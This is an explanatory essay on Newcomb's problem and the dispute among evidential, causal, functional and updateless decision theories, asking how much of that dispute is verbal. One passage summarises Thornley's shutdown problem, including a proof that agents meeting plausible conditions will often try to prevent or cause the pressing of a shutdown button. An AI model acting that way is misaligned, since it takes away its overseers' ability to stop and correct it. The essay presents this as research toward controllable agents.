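# Verbal and substantive disagreement in decision theory

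## Newcomb's problem, the rival theories and what a verbal dispute is

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. It usually evaluates an act by its expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each weighted by a probability. Most decision theorists agree that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, but they disagree about which probabilities to use. According to the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, they have debated this for over fifty years without coming close to a consensus.

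Two people can agree on every payoff and probability in a problem, and even on how much money each of them will probably leave with, and still argue for years about which choice is "rational". If they also share the same aims, it is natural to suspect that they mean different things by "rational". Whether that suspicion is justified depends on the details of the dispute, nearly all of which go back to Newcomb's problem.

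### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a friend of Newcomb's in 1963 and published it in 1969 in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". In the now-standard version, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor who gets such choices right 99% of the time has already forecast what the agent will do. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing and left it empty if she expected two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now will change the contents. The agent knows all this and wants as much money as possible.

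| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Schmidtz and Wright point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's own version, and that he gave no accuracy figure for the predictor, only "enormous confidence" in it. Neither difference affects the structure of the problem.

Nozick tried the problem on friends and students and reported in 1969 that "to almost everyone it is perfectly clear and obvious what should be done" (quoted in Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes*, 2002). But they split almost evenly over the answer, and many on each side thought the other half was "just being silly".

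Later counts favor one choice or the other, but both have substantial support. After Martin Gardner described the problem in *Scientific American* in 1973, Nozick went through the letters from readers. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* gives the tally for the first 148: 89 readers would take one box, 37 would take both, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five proposed some way of cheating, and four argued that no such predictor could exist. By contrast, in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one.

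Both answers are appealing. Almost everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million, almost everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000, and the agent can choose which group to join. But the million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. Slate illustrates this with a version in which the boxes have glass backs and the player's wife sits on the far side of the table. She can see what is inside, and whatever she sees, she hopes her husband takes both.

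### Two ways of doing the sum

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the theory that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news to learn of having done. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the theory that an agent should choose the act whose expected effects are best. Each theory has a formula, and the two formulas differ in a single term:

EDT: value of A = Σ Cr(K | A) × V(A & K), summed over all K

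CDT: value of A = Σ Cr(K) × V(A & K), summed over all K

A is an act. Cr(K) is the agent's credence in K, or how strongly it believes K on a scale from 0 to 1, and Cr(K | A) is its credence in K on the supposition that it does A. V(A & K) is how much the agent values the result of doing A when K is true, which we can measure in dollars in Newcomb's problem. Each K is what the philosopher David Lewis called a dependency hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, such a hypothesis states in full detail how the agent's present acts can and cannot causally affect the things it cares about. Only two matter here: "the opaque box is full, whatever I do" and "the opaque box is empty, whatever I do".

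EDT first. On the supposition that the agent one-boxes, the box is 99% likely to be full. On the supposition that it two-boxes, the box is 1% likely to be full. So:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. It would still recommend one-boxing if the predictor were far less accurate. If her accuracy is q, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth (1 − q) × $1,001,000 + q × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − q × $1,000,000. One-boxing is worth more when q is greater than 1,001,000 / 2,000,000, or 50.05%. Many of Gardner's correspondents worked out the same threshold and saw no remaining puzzle.

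"Accuracy" is ambiguous, though. Slate remarks that an ordinary person could have beaten 70% on *Scientific American* readers by forecasting one-boxing every time, and concludes that a mediocre predictor is enough for the paradox. But a predictor who gets her score that way doesn't produce the paradox, because she always fills the box. Two-boxers then collect $1,001,000, and EDT recommends joining them. The EDT calculation requires a high probability of each forecast *given the matching act*. Schmidtz and Wright credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with a related warning that the probability that a person one-boxes given a forecast of one-boxing is different from the probability of that forecast given that the person one-boxes, and the first can be 90% when the second is not. Two people who both say "the predictor is 99% accurate" may therefore not yet agree on the probabilities. From here on,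 the phrase means that, given each act, the agent considers the matching forecast 99% likely.

In CDT, the weights are the agent's current credences about the box, unconditional on the act. The credence that the box is full is p.

One-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is exactly $1,000 better whatever the value of p, so an agent should two-box whether it is sure that the box is full or sure that it is empty. This is the algebraic form of the dominance argument illustrated by the glass-backed box.

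The states in CDT's sum have to be things the agent cannot influence. This rules out dividing the possibilities into "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", because whether the forecast is right depends causally on the act. With the contents fixed, an agent who switches from one box to two turns a correct forecast into a mistaken one. That division would reverse CDT's answer: with a credence of 0.99 that the predictor is right, the formula would return $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. Schmidtz and Wright set out both this table and the one CDT uses.

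Discarding the information in Cr(K | A) needs a justification, and even Lewis granted the appeal of keeping it. Lewis's *Causal decision theory* opens by praising the older theory, which doesn't mention causal relations, as simple, elegant and powerful. Nozick was dissatisfied with that theory because of a different sort of case, which he retold in Gardner's column. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for the disease also brings a bent for scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene, so he picks baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since nobody can change who his father was by playing baseball. On this view, the choice in Newcomb's problem likewise cannot change whether the million is in the box.

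Nozick also saw the weakness in arguing this way. An easy case does not settle a hard case that resembles it, because whatever makes one easy and the other hard might also be a reason to decide them differently. His caution turned out to matter because the two newer theories start from the idea that a predictor and a gene are not alike.

According to Slate, Nozick noticed that resolute two-boxers switch when the sure $1,000 shrinks to $1, and that nearly all one-boxers switch when it grows to $900,000. This suggests that few people consistently follow either CDT or EDT. CDT doesn't justify the first switch, because two-boxing still yields an extra dollar. EDT doesn't justify the second, at least for an agent who values money in proportion to its amount. With $900,000 in the transparent box and a 99% predictor, one-boxing still has an expected value of $990,000, compared with $910,000 for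 two-boxing. The evidence is weaker for one-boxers, however, since they might switch out of caution about risk. Nozick concluded that nobody is completely confident in either argument, and by the 1990s he wanted to give some weight to both.

### Functional and updateless decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the theory that an agent should choose as if settling the output of its decision function wherever that function is run or predicted. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare the agent and the predictor's model of the agent to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither causes the other to show 7336, but if both are adding 6288 and 1048 they will show the same number, and it makes no sense to imagine one of them changing alone. A gene that causes disease is not calculating anything about the agent's choice, so FDT does not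 treat it this way. FDT evaluates outputs of the agent's decision function, using the agent's model of the world and a map of what depends on that function, including forecasts of it and the agent's own bodily movements. To weigh two-boxing, an FDT agent sets the function's output to "two-box" and recomputes everything downstream, including the forecast. A CDT agent instead sets its physical act and recomputes what is downstream of that, which does not include the forecast. FDT's expected payoffs are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, the same as EDT's, though FDT calculates them differently. The theory's weak point is the map, because physical causes leave traces that experiments can detect, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general method for working out what depends on a mathematical function. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

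Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the theory that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it observed anything. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe. Wei Dai proposed the idea in a LessWrong forum post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009. In Dai's first version, the agent chose an output for the input it had actually received, but without eliminating the possibilities which that input ruled out. A later version, which *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) sets out formally, compares whole policies. Before receiving any input, the agent uses its starting beliefs to compute EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E) for every policy f, where E ranges over possible histories of the world, U(E) is how good a history is, and M(f, E) is how probable the agent takes that history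 to be if it implements f. It then picks the policy with the highest EU, waits for an observation, and does whatever the policy assigns to that observation.

In the standard Newcomb's problem, the agent observes nothing about the opaque box's contents before choosing, so a policy is simply "take one" or "take both", and UDT recommends taking one box with the usual numbers. UDT does not update on observations, which starts to matter when the agent observes something relevant before choosing, as it does if both boxes are transparent. The motive, according to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, is consistency over time, since in some problems agents following CDT or EDT would agree in advance to a course of action and then refuse to carry it out. FDT is closely related to UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that their preferred version of FDT also has the agent choose among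 policies, and that the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents.

All of these theories tell the agent to maximise an expected value, but they differ in what they hold fixed when the agent imagines an act. EDT holds fixed only the agent's beliefs, conditioned on the act. CDT holds fixed everything the act does not cause, and FDT holds fixed everything that does not depend on the decision function. UDT also ignores what the agent has since learned. This difference is quite narrow for such a long argument, which is one reason to wonder how much of the argument is about words.

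### What a verbal dispute is

A verbal dispute is a disagreement that exists only because the parties use a word differently. Chalmers begins *Verbal Disputes* with an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. The dispute is over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being to the north of the squirrel, then to the east, south and west. He does not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then at its side, then behind it, because the squirrel never shows him its back. Distinguishing these two meanings resolves the dispute.

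Chalmers offers a more exact statement as a first approximation. A dispute over a sentence is verbal when the parties disagree about what some expression in it means, and that disagreement is the whole source of the dispute. The word "whole" is needed because many disputes are only partly verbal. The statement also covers people who do not, strictly, mean different things. Suppose both parties in James's squirrel example intend "go round" in its ordinary English sense, and one of them is wrong about what that sense is. Their argument is still pointless. Similarly, if "rational" turned out to have a single fixed meaning in English, that could show that one side in decision theory had been misusing the word, but it would not show how many boxes to take.

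At least one dispute among decision theorists looks largely verbal. Brian Hedden has defended what he calls counterfactual decision theory as a different and better theory than causal decision theory (CDT). Gallow replies, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, that the founders of CDT stated their theories in terms of what would happen if the agent were to act, so Hedden's preferred formula is one of theirs. Part of the dispute is historical, about what the founders meant, but Gallow finds no disagreement over the formula between Hedden and the founders who used it.

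The same sentence can also express a disagreement about facts. If two people agree about the man's path but one thinks the animal was a squirrel and the other a mouse, they disagree about whether "he went round the squirrel" is true, and a closer look could settle the question. Newcomb's problem also attracts factual disagreements. Slate's writer would take both boxes against a predictor working from statistics, but probably only one against a god or a genuine clairvoyant, for fear that the choice might somehow affect the earlier forecast. Someone who believes that disagrees with the ordinary two-boxer about what causes what. CDT itself would recommend one box to an agent who was confident enough that the choice affects the forecast.

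People can also disagree about what to do. Suppose two trustees face Newcomb's problem on behalf of a charity and must make a single choice between them. They have the same beliefs about the predictor and the same wish to raise money, and they agree to stop using the word "rational". If one still wants to take both boxes and the other still wants to leave the $1,000 behind, they have a disagreement that defining terms won't resolve, even if they agree on every fact about the boxes. We can test whether the real parties disagree in this way by removing the contested word and seeing what disagreement remains.

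The boundary between words and action is not always clear. Chalmers points out that some words, such as "torture" and "terrorism", are so loaded that it matters a great deal what people apply them to. "Rational" is plausibly another. Calling a choice irrational is a criticism, so people who agree about everything else may still care who is criticised.

Under one common criterion, which Chalmers accepts as a reasonable guide, a dispute over a sentence is verbal if the sentence is by definition equivalent to one claim for the first party and another for the second, and the parties agree about the truth of both claims. Suppose that in the argument over Newcomb's problem, one party uses "one-boxing is rational" to mean by definition that one-boxing scores highest on the EDT formula, and the other uses it to mean that one-boxing scores highest on the CDT formula. Both parties can calculate the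 scores, so they agree that the first claim is true and the second is false. On that supposition, their dispute is verbal.

The supposition is doubtful, because people offer the formulas as answers to a question about how to choose, and hardly anyone treats them as definitions. In 1973 one of Gardner's readers, Stephen Weiss of Morgantown, West Virginia, tried to reconcile the two sides along these lines. He suggested that taking one box maximises expectation and taking both maximises correct decision, so each side is right about a different thing. Nozick objected in Gardner's column that this doesn't explain why the correct decision is not the one that maximises expectation. If "correct" and "maximises expectation" were only labels for two quantities, no explanation would be needed. Nozick thought one was needed, because the person facing the boxes can act on only one of the two.

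## The view that the two sides answer different questions

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks a good part of the disagreement between philosophers and AI researchers about decision theory is semantic. In an outtake from a podcast interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the interviewer asked him why philosophers take so little interest in theories like updateless decision theory (UDT). He answered that the two communities have different projects. People who build AI systems want to understand decisions well enough to build a machine that makes them, while philosophers are interested in other questions and use words like "right" differently.

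Christiano arranges the theories in a grid according to two disputes. One is between causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), and the other is about whether the agent should update on what it has observed before choosing. He calls the argument about updating largely semantic, but he does not say this about CDT and EDT. He thinks nearly everyone is uncertain about that dispute and that the split follows community lines only loosely. Most philosophers favor CDT, but reasonable ones defend EDT, and he counts Yudkowsky as closer to the causal side.

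The diagnosis therefore covers the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, but not the standard version, where updating makes no difference. In the transparent version, the predictor supplies the million only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. If the agent sees the million, CDT and EDT both recommend taking everything, since the agent now knows what is in each box. UDT recommends leaving the $1,000, because agents with that policy are the ones who usually see the million.

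Christiano argued that the disagreement over such cases disappears when the question is how to design an AI. Building a machine that follows CDT would have bad consequences, so causal decision theorists should, by their own standard, advise against it. He conceded that philosophers rarely think about that question, so his claim is a prediction about what they would say if pressed. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, provided some support for it in a 2019 forum discussion of Christiano's remarks. Garfinkel was sympathetic to CDT but did not want anyone to build AI systems that consistently act on it. As far as he could tell, neither did the few other people he knew who favored CDT, though he acknowledged that this was a small sample.

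### Criterion and procedure

Garfinkel also explained how someone can favor CDT and not want machines to follow it. A criterion of rightness is a claim about what makes a decision rational, whatever method produced it. A decision procedure is a method or algorithm that an agent follows in order to decide. "CDT" can refer to either, so he gave each its own label:

- R_CDT is the claim that a decision is rational only if it is the one that can be expected to cause the largest increase in value.
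- P_CDT is the procedure of taking only the acts that are rational according to R_CDT.

R_CDT is a claim that a person can believe or deny, while P_CDT is a procedure that an agent can run, with good or bad results. Garfinkel had the impression that philosophers who say "CDT" mostly mean R_CDT, while people in AI safety mostly mean P_CDT. He thought it was hardly meaningful to talk about "using" CDT in the philosophers' sense.

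MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, illustrates the same distinction with chess. The standard for judging who has won is checkmate, but a player who thought only about that standard would play terribly. Good players also rely on rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill makes a similar point about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that maximizes total wellbeing. A utilitarian may do more good by following a rule like "almost never lie" than by calculating the effects of each lie.

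A criterion and a procedure can differ for two reasons. The first is limited computing power. Chess players, for example, need rules of thumb only because they can't search every line of play. The second and more interesting reason is that people respond to what sort of agent they are dealing with, which matters even for an agent who never miscalculates. MacAskill imagines someone who learns that utilitarianism is true and then starts to come across as a person who uses others as means to an end. This person could calculate correctly every time and still do less good than before, because people now keep their distance. Newcomb's predictor is an extreme case of someone who responds to an agent in this way.

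### Why a believer in R_CDT may refuse to build a P_CDT agent

Suppose an engineer accepts R_CDT and has to build a machine that will face the standard Newcomb problem for her. She keeps whatever it wins. The predictor will examine the finished machine, make a 99% reliable forecast and then prepare the opaque box.

1. Building a machine is an act, so R_CDT applies to it. The engineer should build whatever can be expected to have the best effects.
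2. Her choice of design affects what the predictor finds, and through that it affects what goes into the box.
3. A P_CDT machine will take both boxes, and the predictor will probably foresee this. The engineer can expect $11,000, the same figure that EDT gives for two-boxing.
4. If she builds a machine that takes one box, she can expect $990,000. R_CDT therefore implies that she should build the one-boxer.
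5. The machine later stands in front of the boxes, and nothing it does can change their contents. R_CDT implies that its choice of one box is irrational, because it gives up $1,000.

Steps 4 and 5 are consistent because the engineer's act influences the forecast and the machine's act does not. We can also replace the machine with the engineer herself. If she could retrain herself as a one-boxer before the predictor examined her, then by the same calculation, she should do so. This makes CDT self-effacing, meaning that in some situations it recommends that agents stop following it.

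The order of events matters. If the predictor made her forecast last week by studying the engineer, and has already prepared the box, the machine's design can't affect what is in it. R_CDT then favors the two-boxing machine by $1,000. So a believer in R_CDT may refuse to build a P_CDT agent, but doesn't always have to.

These labels make it easy to construct a purely verbal dispute. An AI researcher says that CDT is wrong, meaning that nobody should build P_CDT into a machine that predictors will examine. A philosopher replies that CDT is correct, meaning R_CDT. If the philosopher wouldn't build the machine either, and the researcher has no objection to R_CDT, they agree about both claims and differ only in what they use "CDT" to mean.

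The same explanation does not work for a dispute between philosophers who accept CDT and those who accept EDT. Both offer a criterion and apply it to the same act by the same agent, so they give different answers to the same question. That is a good reason for Christiano to have left their dispute out of his diagnosis.

### Parfit's armed robbery

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, defends the idea that a theory of rationality could recommend becoming irrational, which may seem paradoxical. He uses a case that he names after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Ignoring the threat would be irrational, but giving in is dangerous too, because the robber might kill the whole family to reduce his chance of being caught.

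The man has a drug that will make him very irrational for a short time. If he takes it, the robber will see that threats can no longer get him the gold and that the man is in no state to call the police. The robber will then have less reason to kill anyone, so it is rational for the man to take the drug. While drugged, he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

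Parfit was arguing with the philosopher David Gauthier, who held that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that it is in the agent's interests to have. Gauthier objected that the crazy behavior is useful because it convinces the robber. If that is right, the acts benefit the man, so they are rational on any view, and the case is not an example of rational irrationality.

Parfit answers by changing the case so that the robber watches the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The burning then convinces nobody of anything, and its only effect is the loss of the manuscripts. It is still good for the man to be in the drugged state, but nothing he does because of it is good for him. Gauthier's view implies that burning the manuscripts is still rational, which Parfit finds hard to believe.

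On the standard view, which judges each act by its own expected benefit, people should try to acquire dispositions that benefit them. Gauthier agrees, so he and Parfit would both tell the man to take the drug. According to Parfit, they disagree only over whether acting on such a disposition, once acquired, is rational.

Parfit also notes that people in this position cannot do everything the standard view counts as rational, because acquiring the useful disposition is itself one of the acts that view requires. The engineer who could retrain herself is in the same position. According to R_CDT, it is irrational for her not to retrain, but if she does, she will later act irrationally by passing up $1,000. R_CDT still ranks retraining first.

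The remaining disagreement between Parfit and Gauthier is about more than labels, because whether we call an act irrational can matter to the person deciding whether to do it. It makes no difference to the drugged man, who is past taking advice. But Parfit also discusses people who have gained from being trustworthy and could now break a promise secretly, to their own advantage. Someone in that position can ask whether to keep the promise, and "it would be irrational to" answers her question. It doesn't help her to plead that her trustworthy character leaves her no choice. In Parfit's view, people could have acted otherwise, in the sense that matters, if nothing but their own desires or dispositions stopped them.

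The robbery case is a strong reason to deny that every act that flows from a useful disposition is rational, but it shows less about Newcomb's problem. The drugged man is destroying the things he cares about, whereas a one-boxer is thinking clearly, wants money and usually leaves with a million dollars. A one-boxer can agree with Parfit that burning the manuscripts is irrational and still deny that leaving the $1,000 is comparable.

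### What a theory can evaluate

The arguments about the engineer's machine and Parfit's drug both depend on evaluating something other than a single act. MacAskill calls the things a theory can evaluate "evaluative focal points". The table below lists five that come up in these arguments. Each is judged by its expected effects in the standard Newcomb's problem, assuming that the predictor makes her forecast after the agent or its designer has settled everything except the act.

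| What we evaluate | The question | The answer by expected effects |
|---|---|---|
| Act | What should the agent take, now that the boxes are ready? | Both boxes |
| Policy | Which rule should the agent adopt for responding to whatever it may observe? | One that assigns one-boxing |
| Disposition | What sort of chooser should the agent become? | A one-boxer |
| Algorithm | Which method of deciding should the agent run? | One that outputs one-boxing and is cheap enough to run |
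| Machine design | What should an engineer build? | A one-boxer that is also feasible to train and safe to own |

Two-boxing is the better choice only in the first row, which concerns acts. Someone thinking about acts can therefore keep saying "you should two-box" while someone thinking about any other row keeps saying "you should one-box", and they will not contradict each other.

A theory can also evaluate one thing by way of another. MacAskill's example is rule-consequentialism, an ethical theory that judges sets of rules by their consequences and then judges acts by whether they conform to the best set. The right act under this theory need not be the one with the best consequences.

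Philosophers traditionally divide decision theory into a descriptive branch, about how actual agents behave, and a normative branch, about how rational agents behave. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) adds a third branch, constructive decision theory, about how we want artificial agents to behave and how we can create agents that behave that way. Thornley (2025) describes it as borrowing from philosophy and economics to do AI engineering. The name is new, but he counts several earlier papers on the shutdown problem, from 2015 onward, as examples of it.

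Thornley's own example, the shutdown problem, involves no predictors. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that agents who satisfy certain innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the button. One condition is that an agent's preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available.

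A normative theorist would ask whether a rational agent has to satisfy that condition. Thornley asks whether engineers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help keep the agent under control. A person could consistently hold that every rational agent satisfies the condition and that we should build machines that don't. This is another case where what is rational can differ from what is worth building, and it doesn't rely on a hypothetical like Newcomb's problem.

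The two questions may not be separable. According to a review of José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, he distinguishes three roles for decision theory, including guiding agents' choices and assessing the choices they make. He argues that a theory can't play one of these roles without playing the others, and concludes that no version of decision theory can play any of them. The reviewer was less convinced. But if Bermúdez is right that the roles are inseparable, philosophers can't protect a criterion of rationality from criticism by saying that they never meant it as guidance.

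### "Not playing the same game"

MacAskill applies these distinctions to functional decision theory (FDT). He finds it unclear whether Yudkowsky and Soares mean to evaluate acts, agents, characters, decision procedures or the outputs of procedures, and he quotes passages that support different readings. He reads their most common formulation as a search for the theory that would produce the most utility over an agent's lifetime if the agent ran it. This formulation evaluates procedures and judges acts by whether they conform to the best one, whereas CDT and EDT judge acts directly. MacAskill therefore says that FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT, and he finds it odd that a whole paper compares the three as if they were rivals.

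MacAskill thinks FDT is a poor answer even to its own question, which is what procedure is best to run. He thinks CDT and EDT are poor answers to it too. The best procedure depends on what the world is like. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, it would be better to run almost anything else. And no human brain could carry out the calculations of any of these theories at every moment. MacAskill says he runs none of them and is very glad of it. He relies on rough heuristics, and expects that a serious answer to "what should we code into an AI?" would be similarly messy.

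His own proposal keeps CDT but applies it to more than acts. In his global expected utility theory, the right act is the one that maximizes expected utility, and the same goes for characters, rules and anything else we can evaluate. Global CDT is the version that uses causal expected utility. He applies it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Defecting is the right act, assuming that the other player would put the money to poor use. But the right character may still be a cooperative one, for instance if other people can tell what one's character is or offer future opportunities only to those who have cooperated before.

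MacAskill doesn't like to call this "rational irrationality", because no single thing is both rational and irrational. The act is irrational, and it results from a disposition that is rational to have. Parfit's robbery example has the same structure, despite the title of his paper.

Global CDT lets a causal decision theorist accept most of what AI researchers say about which agents do well, but it is less successful at reconciling the two sides. Suppose a person with the cooperative disposition is now in the dilemma and can still override that disposition. According to global CDT, she has the right character but should defect. As in Nozick's reply to Weiss, she can act on only one of these verdicts. A defender of global CDT can reply that the verdict about acts settles what she should do now, while the verdict about character was advice for an earlier time, when she could still influence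 how others would treat her. This reply is coherent, but it only repeats CDT's answer about the act, so anyone who thought she should cooperate will still think so.

### Renaming the project

A proposal from July 2026 goes further and supposes that the people who developed FDT and UDT were mistaken in thinking they were doing decision theory at all. Decision theory would keep the question of which choices are rational, and the updateless project would be renamed "commitment theory", the study of how to bind one's future self to choices that will not be rational when the time comes.

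The argument starts from a case of blackmail, in which a near-perfect predictor has embarrassing information about you and can demand $100 to keep it quiet. Making the threat leaves him slightly worse off if you refuse, so he makes it only if he expects you to pay. Everyone agrees that you should commit in advance to refusing if you can, because then he won't threaten you. There are too many situations like this to list beforehand. The author therefore proposes making one general commitment, as soon as possible, to do from then on whatever it would have been good to have committed to.

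A person who has made this commitment acts very much like an FDT agent. Suppose a driver will rescue a traveler dying in the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 once they reach town, where she can't make him pay. Without the commitment, he wouldn't pay, so she would leave him in the desert. With it, he is rescued and pays. He can still believe that paying is irrational in the philosophers' sense, and he needs no strange metaphysics in which choices affect the past. The only normative claim he has to accept is that people should make the commitment.

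By its author's own account, the new name leaves several things out:

- It covers only the dispute about updating. A commitment theorist still has to work out what depends on a choice, for example when the other player is similar to her but not identical, and this is where CDT and EDT disagree.
- Whether people can really keep such a commitment when their lives are at stake is an empirical question. It becomes pressing in cases like MacAskill's Bomb, where keeping it means certain death.
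- The author does not in the end prefer this framing, and thinks it fails as a full justification. Anyone who tries to explain why the costly act is *correct*, and not merely something one is bound to do, will run into metaphysical questions about other possible realities and the nature of computations.

The author also argues that global CDT can't serve the same purpose. Suppose a predictor asks for money because a coin landed tails, and would have paid out on heads to anyone it expected to pay on tails. If physical law had already determined the result, heads was never going to happen. A person who has learned this and updates on it will see no point in paying, even if she evaluates dispositions as well as acts. Unless she bound herself earlier, she will pay only if she follows a rule about what she *would have* committed to.

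The author calls the general commitment tautologically good, but this seems too hasty. Under CDT, committing today is useful only because of forecasts that somebody makes after today. If a predictor made her forecast last year, a commitment that covers her has a downside and cannot cause any benefit, so a causal decision theorist would prefer a narrower one that leaves her out. The author acknowledges this gap but thinks it hardly matters for human beings, since nobody has been predicting us in enough detail. That may well be true, but it is a fact about our situation, so it does not make the commitment tautologically good.

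The author describes the commitment as a deep psychological change, something like loyalty to one's past self. If the traveler cares about loyalty for its own sake when the time comes to pay, then his aims have changed, and CDT itself may recommend paying, because by refusing he would lose something he values. If he cares only about his money and his life, and he can still walk away, then decision theory and commitment theory give him conflicting advice, and giving the theories different names doesn't settle which he should follow.

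### Bensinger's reply

The diagnosis depends on the assumption that advocates of FDT and UDT aren't offering a criterion of rightness. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with Yudkowsky and Soares, rejected that assumption in his exchange with Garfinkel. He said MIRI's researchers care mainly about the criterion. FDT is called "functional" rather than "algorithmic" because it concerns which outputs an agent should produce, whatever internal process produces them. MIRI's researchers took the strange advice that CDT and EDT give as a sign that people misunderstand what good decisions are, even at the level of the criterion. They were never chiefly worried that somebody would program CDT into an AI.

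Bensinger also denied that an interest in algorithms separates his side from philosophers. When CDT turned out to give no stable advice in certain problems, the philosophers James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius responded with step-by-step procedures meant to capture the reasoning behind CDT, and nobody accused them of changing the subject. Advocates of FDT had noticed the gap between R_CDT and P_CDT long before and treat it as evidence against CDT. He said they belong to an existing "success-first" tradition in philosophy that ties rationality closely to how well agents do.

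Bensinger also thought that "what makes a decision good inside a brain?" and "what makes a decision good inside an AI?" are the same question. The rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators, even though they work out sums in different ways. A human who builds an AI, an AI that builds a second AI and a person who tries to improve her own habits of thought are all handing decisions over to a later reasoner, and Bensinger saw no deep difference between them. The advice applies to people as well as machines. He pointed out that if technology made it easy to copy human minds, a person could face a prisoner's dilemma against her own copy, in which CDT would tell her to defect and UDT would tell her to cooperate.

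Garfinkel agreed with him about brains and machines. Garfinkel's own distinction was between a normative claim and a process for making decisions, and either can concern a human or a computer, so for part of the exchange the two were themselves talking past each other. But the claim that MIRI wanted a criterion directly challenged the diagnosis, and the FDT paper contains some evidence for that claim. As Garfinkel had noted, its abstract presents the work as being about normative principles. He had taken this as a sign that the authors were blurring two questions, but it is also what one would expect if they did mean to propose a criterion.

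Garfinkel had described a possible version of such a criterion, which he called R_UDT. Under R_UDT, an act is rational only if it would have been chosen by the procedure that would produce the most expected value if the agent followed it consistently over its lifetime. He said that if MIRI's researchers believed this, they had a real and interesting disagreement with most academic decision theorists, who ought to care whether it was true. He doubted that it made much difference to AI design, since R_CDT and R_UDT both seem to favor building machines that one-box even when the boxes are transparent. But the two criteria differ on whether an agent who can see the million should also take the other $1,000. Garfinkel tentatively thought that if any criterion is correct, it is more likely to be R_CDT, under which the agent should take both, while Bensinger thought the agent should leave the $1,000.

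## The view that the rational choice is the one that succeeds

We could stop arguing about the word "rational" by finding out which agents do well and counting their choices as the rational ones. This is the approach of the "success-first" tradition, in which Bensinger placed FDT. Greene gives the fullest defense of it in *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018). Greene thinks decision theorists should justify their theories by results and work out the underlying principles afterwards.

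Greene compares the decision theorist to a pharmaceutical scientist, who varies the treatment and measures the effect on the disease. The decision theorist varies either the act or the decision theory and measures how well things turn out by the agent's own standards, though only in thought experiments. Greene takes the approach from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied coordination games. In one of them, two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails and win a prize if they match. Under standard game theory, each should pick at random, which works half the time, but a large majority of people name heads and so match more often. Schelling held that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is a rational one, whatever the rationale behind it.

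An obvious worry about this view is that decision theories give advice based on what an agent believes, while results depend on what is true. In Newcomb's problem, Nozick's agent is extremely confident in the predictor, but we can't infer from this how much anyone wins. Greene's solution is to describe the agent's beliefs in full, imagine a world in which they are accurate, and work out the average results there. People who say that one-boxers tend to end up richer already reason this way.

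If we vary the act and hold fixed everything it does not cause, two-boxing earns $1,000 more than one-boxing, whether or not the agent can see into the boxes. If we instead vary the decision theory, the forecast changes with it, and theories that recommend one-boxing earn far more in both cases. Greene concludes that one-boxers and two-boxers can both reason causally, and that they disagree about whether to vary the act or the theory.

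Greene prefers to test theories by experiment. False beliefs, weak abilities and bad luck can all keep people from getting what they want, but it would be odd if their rationality did too. This argument is appealing but not compelling, because, as Greene acknowledges, those who think rationality depends on the effects of acts can accept that rational agents sometimes end up worse off. Experiments can't show whether rationality depends on the effects of acts or on how well agents fare.

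According to Greene, a test of a decision theory starts when the agent can first adopt the theory. If the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, no theory the agent adopts can affect it, and we would be testing whatever produced the agent. So Greene's argument for one-boxing, like the engineer's reason for building a one-boxer, requires the forecast to come late enough, while FDT has no such requirement.

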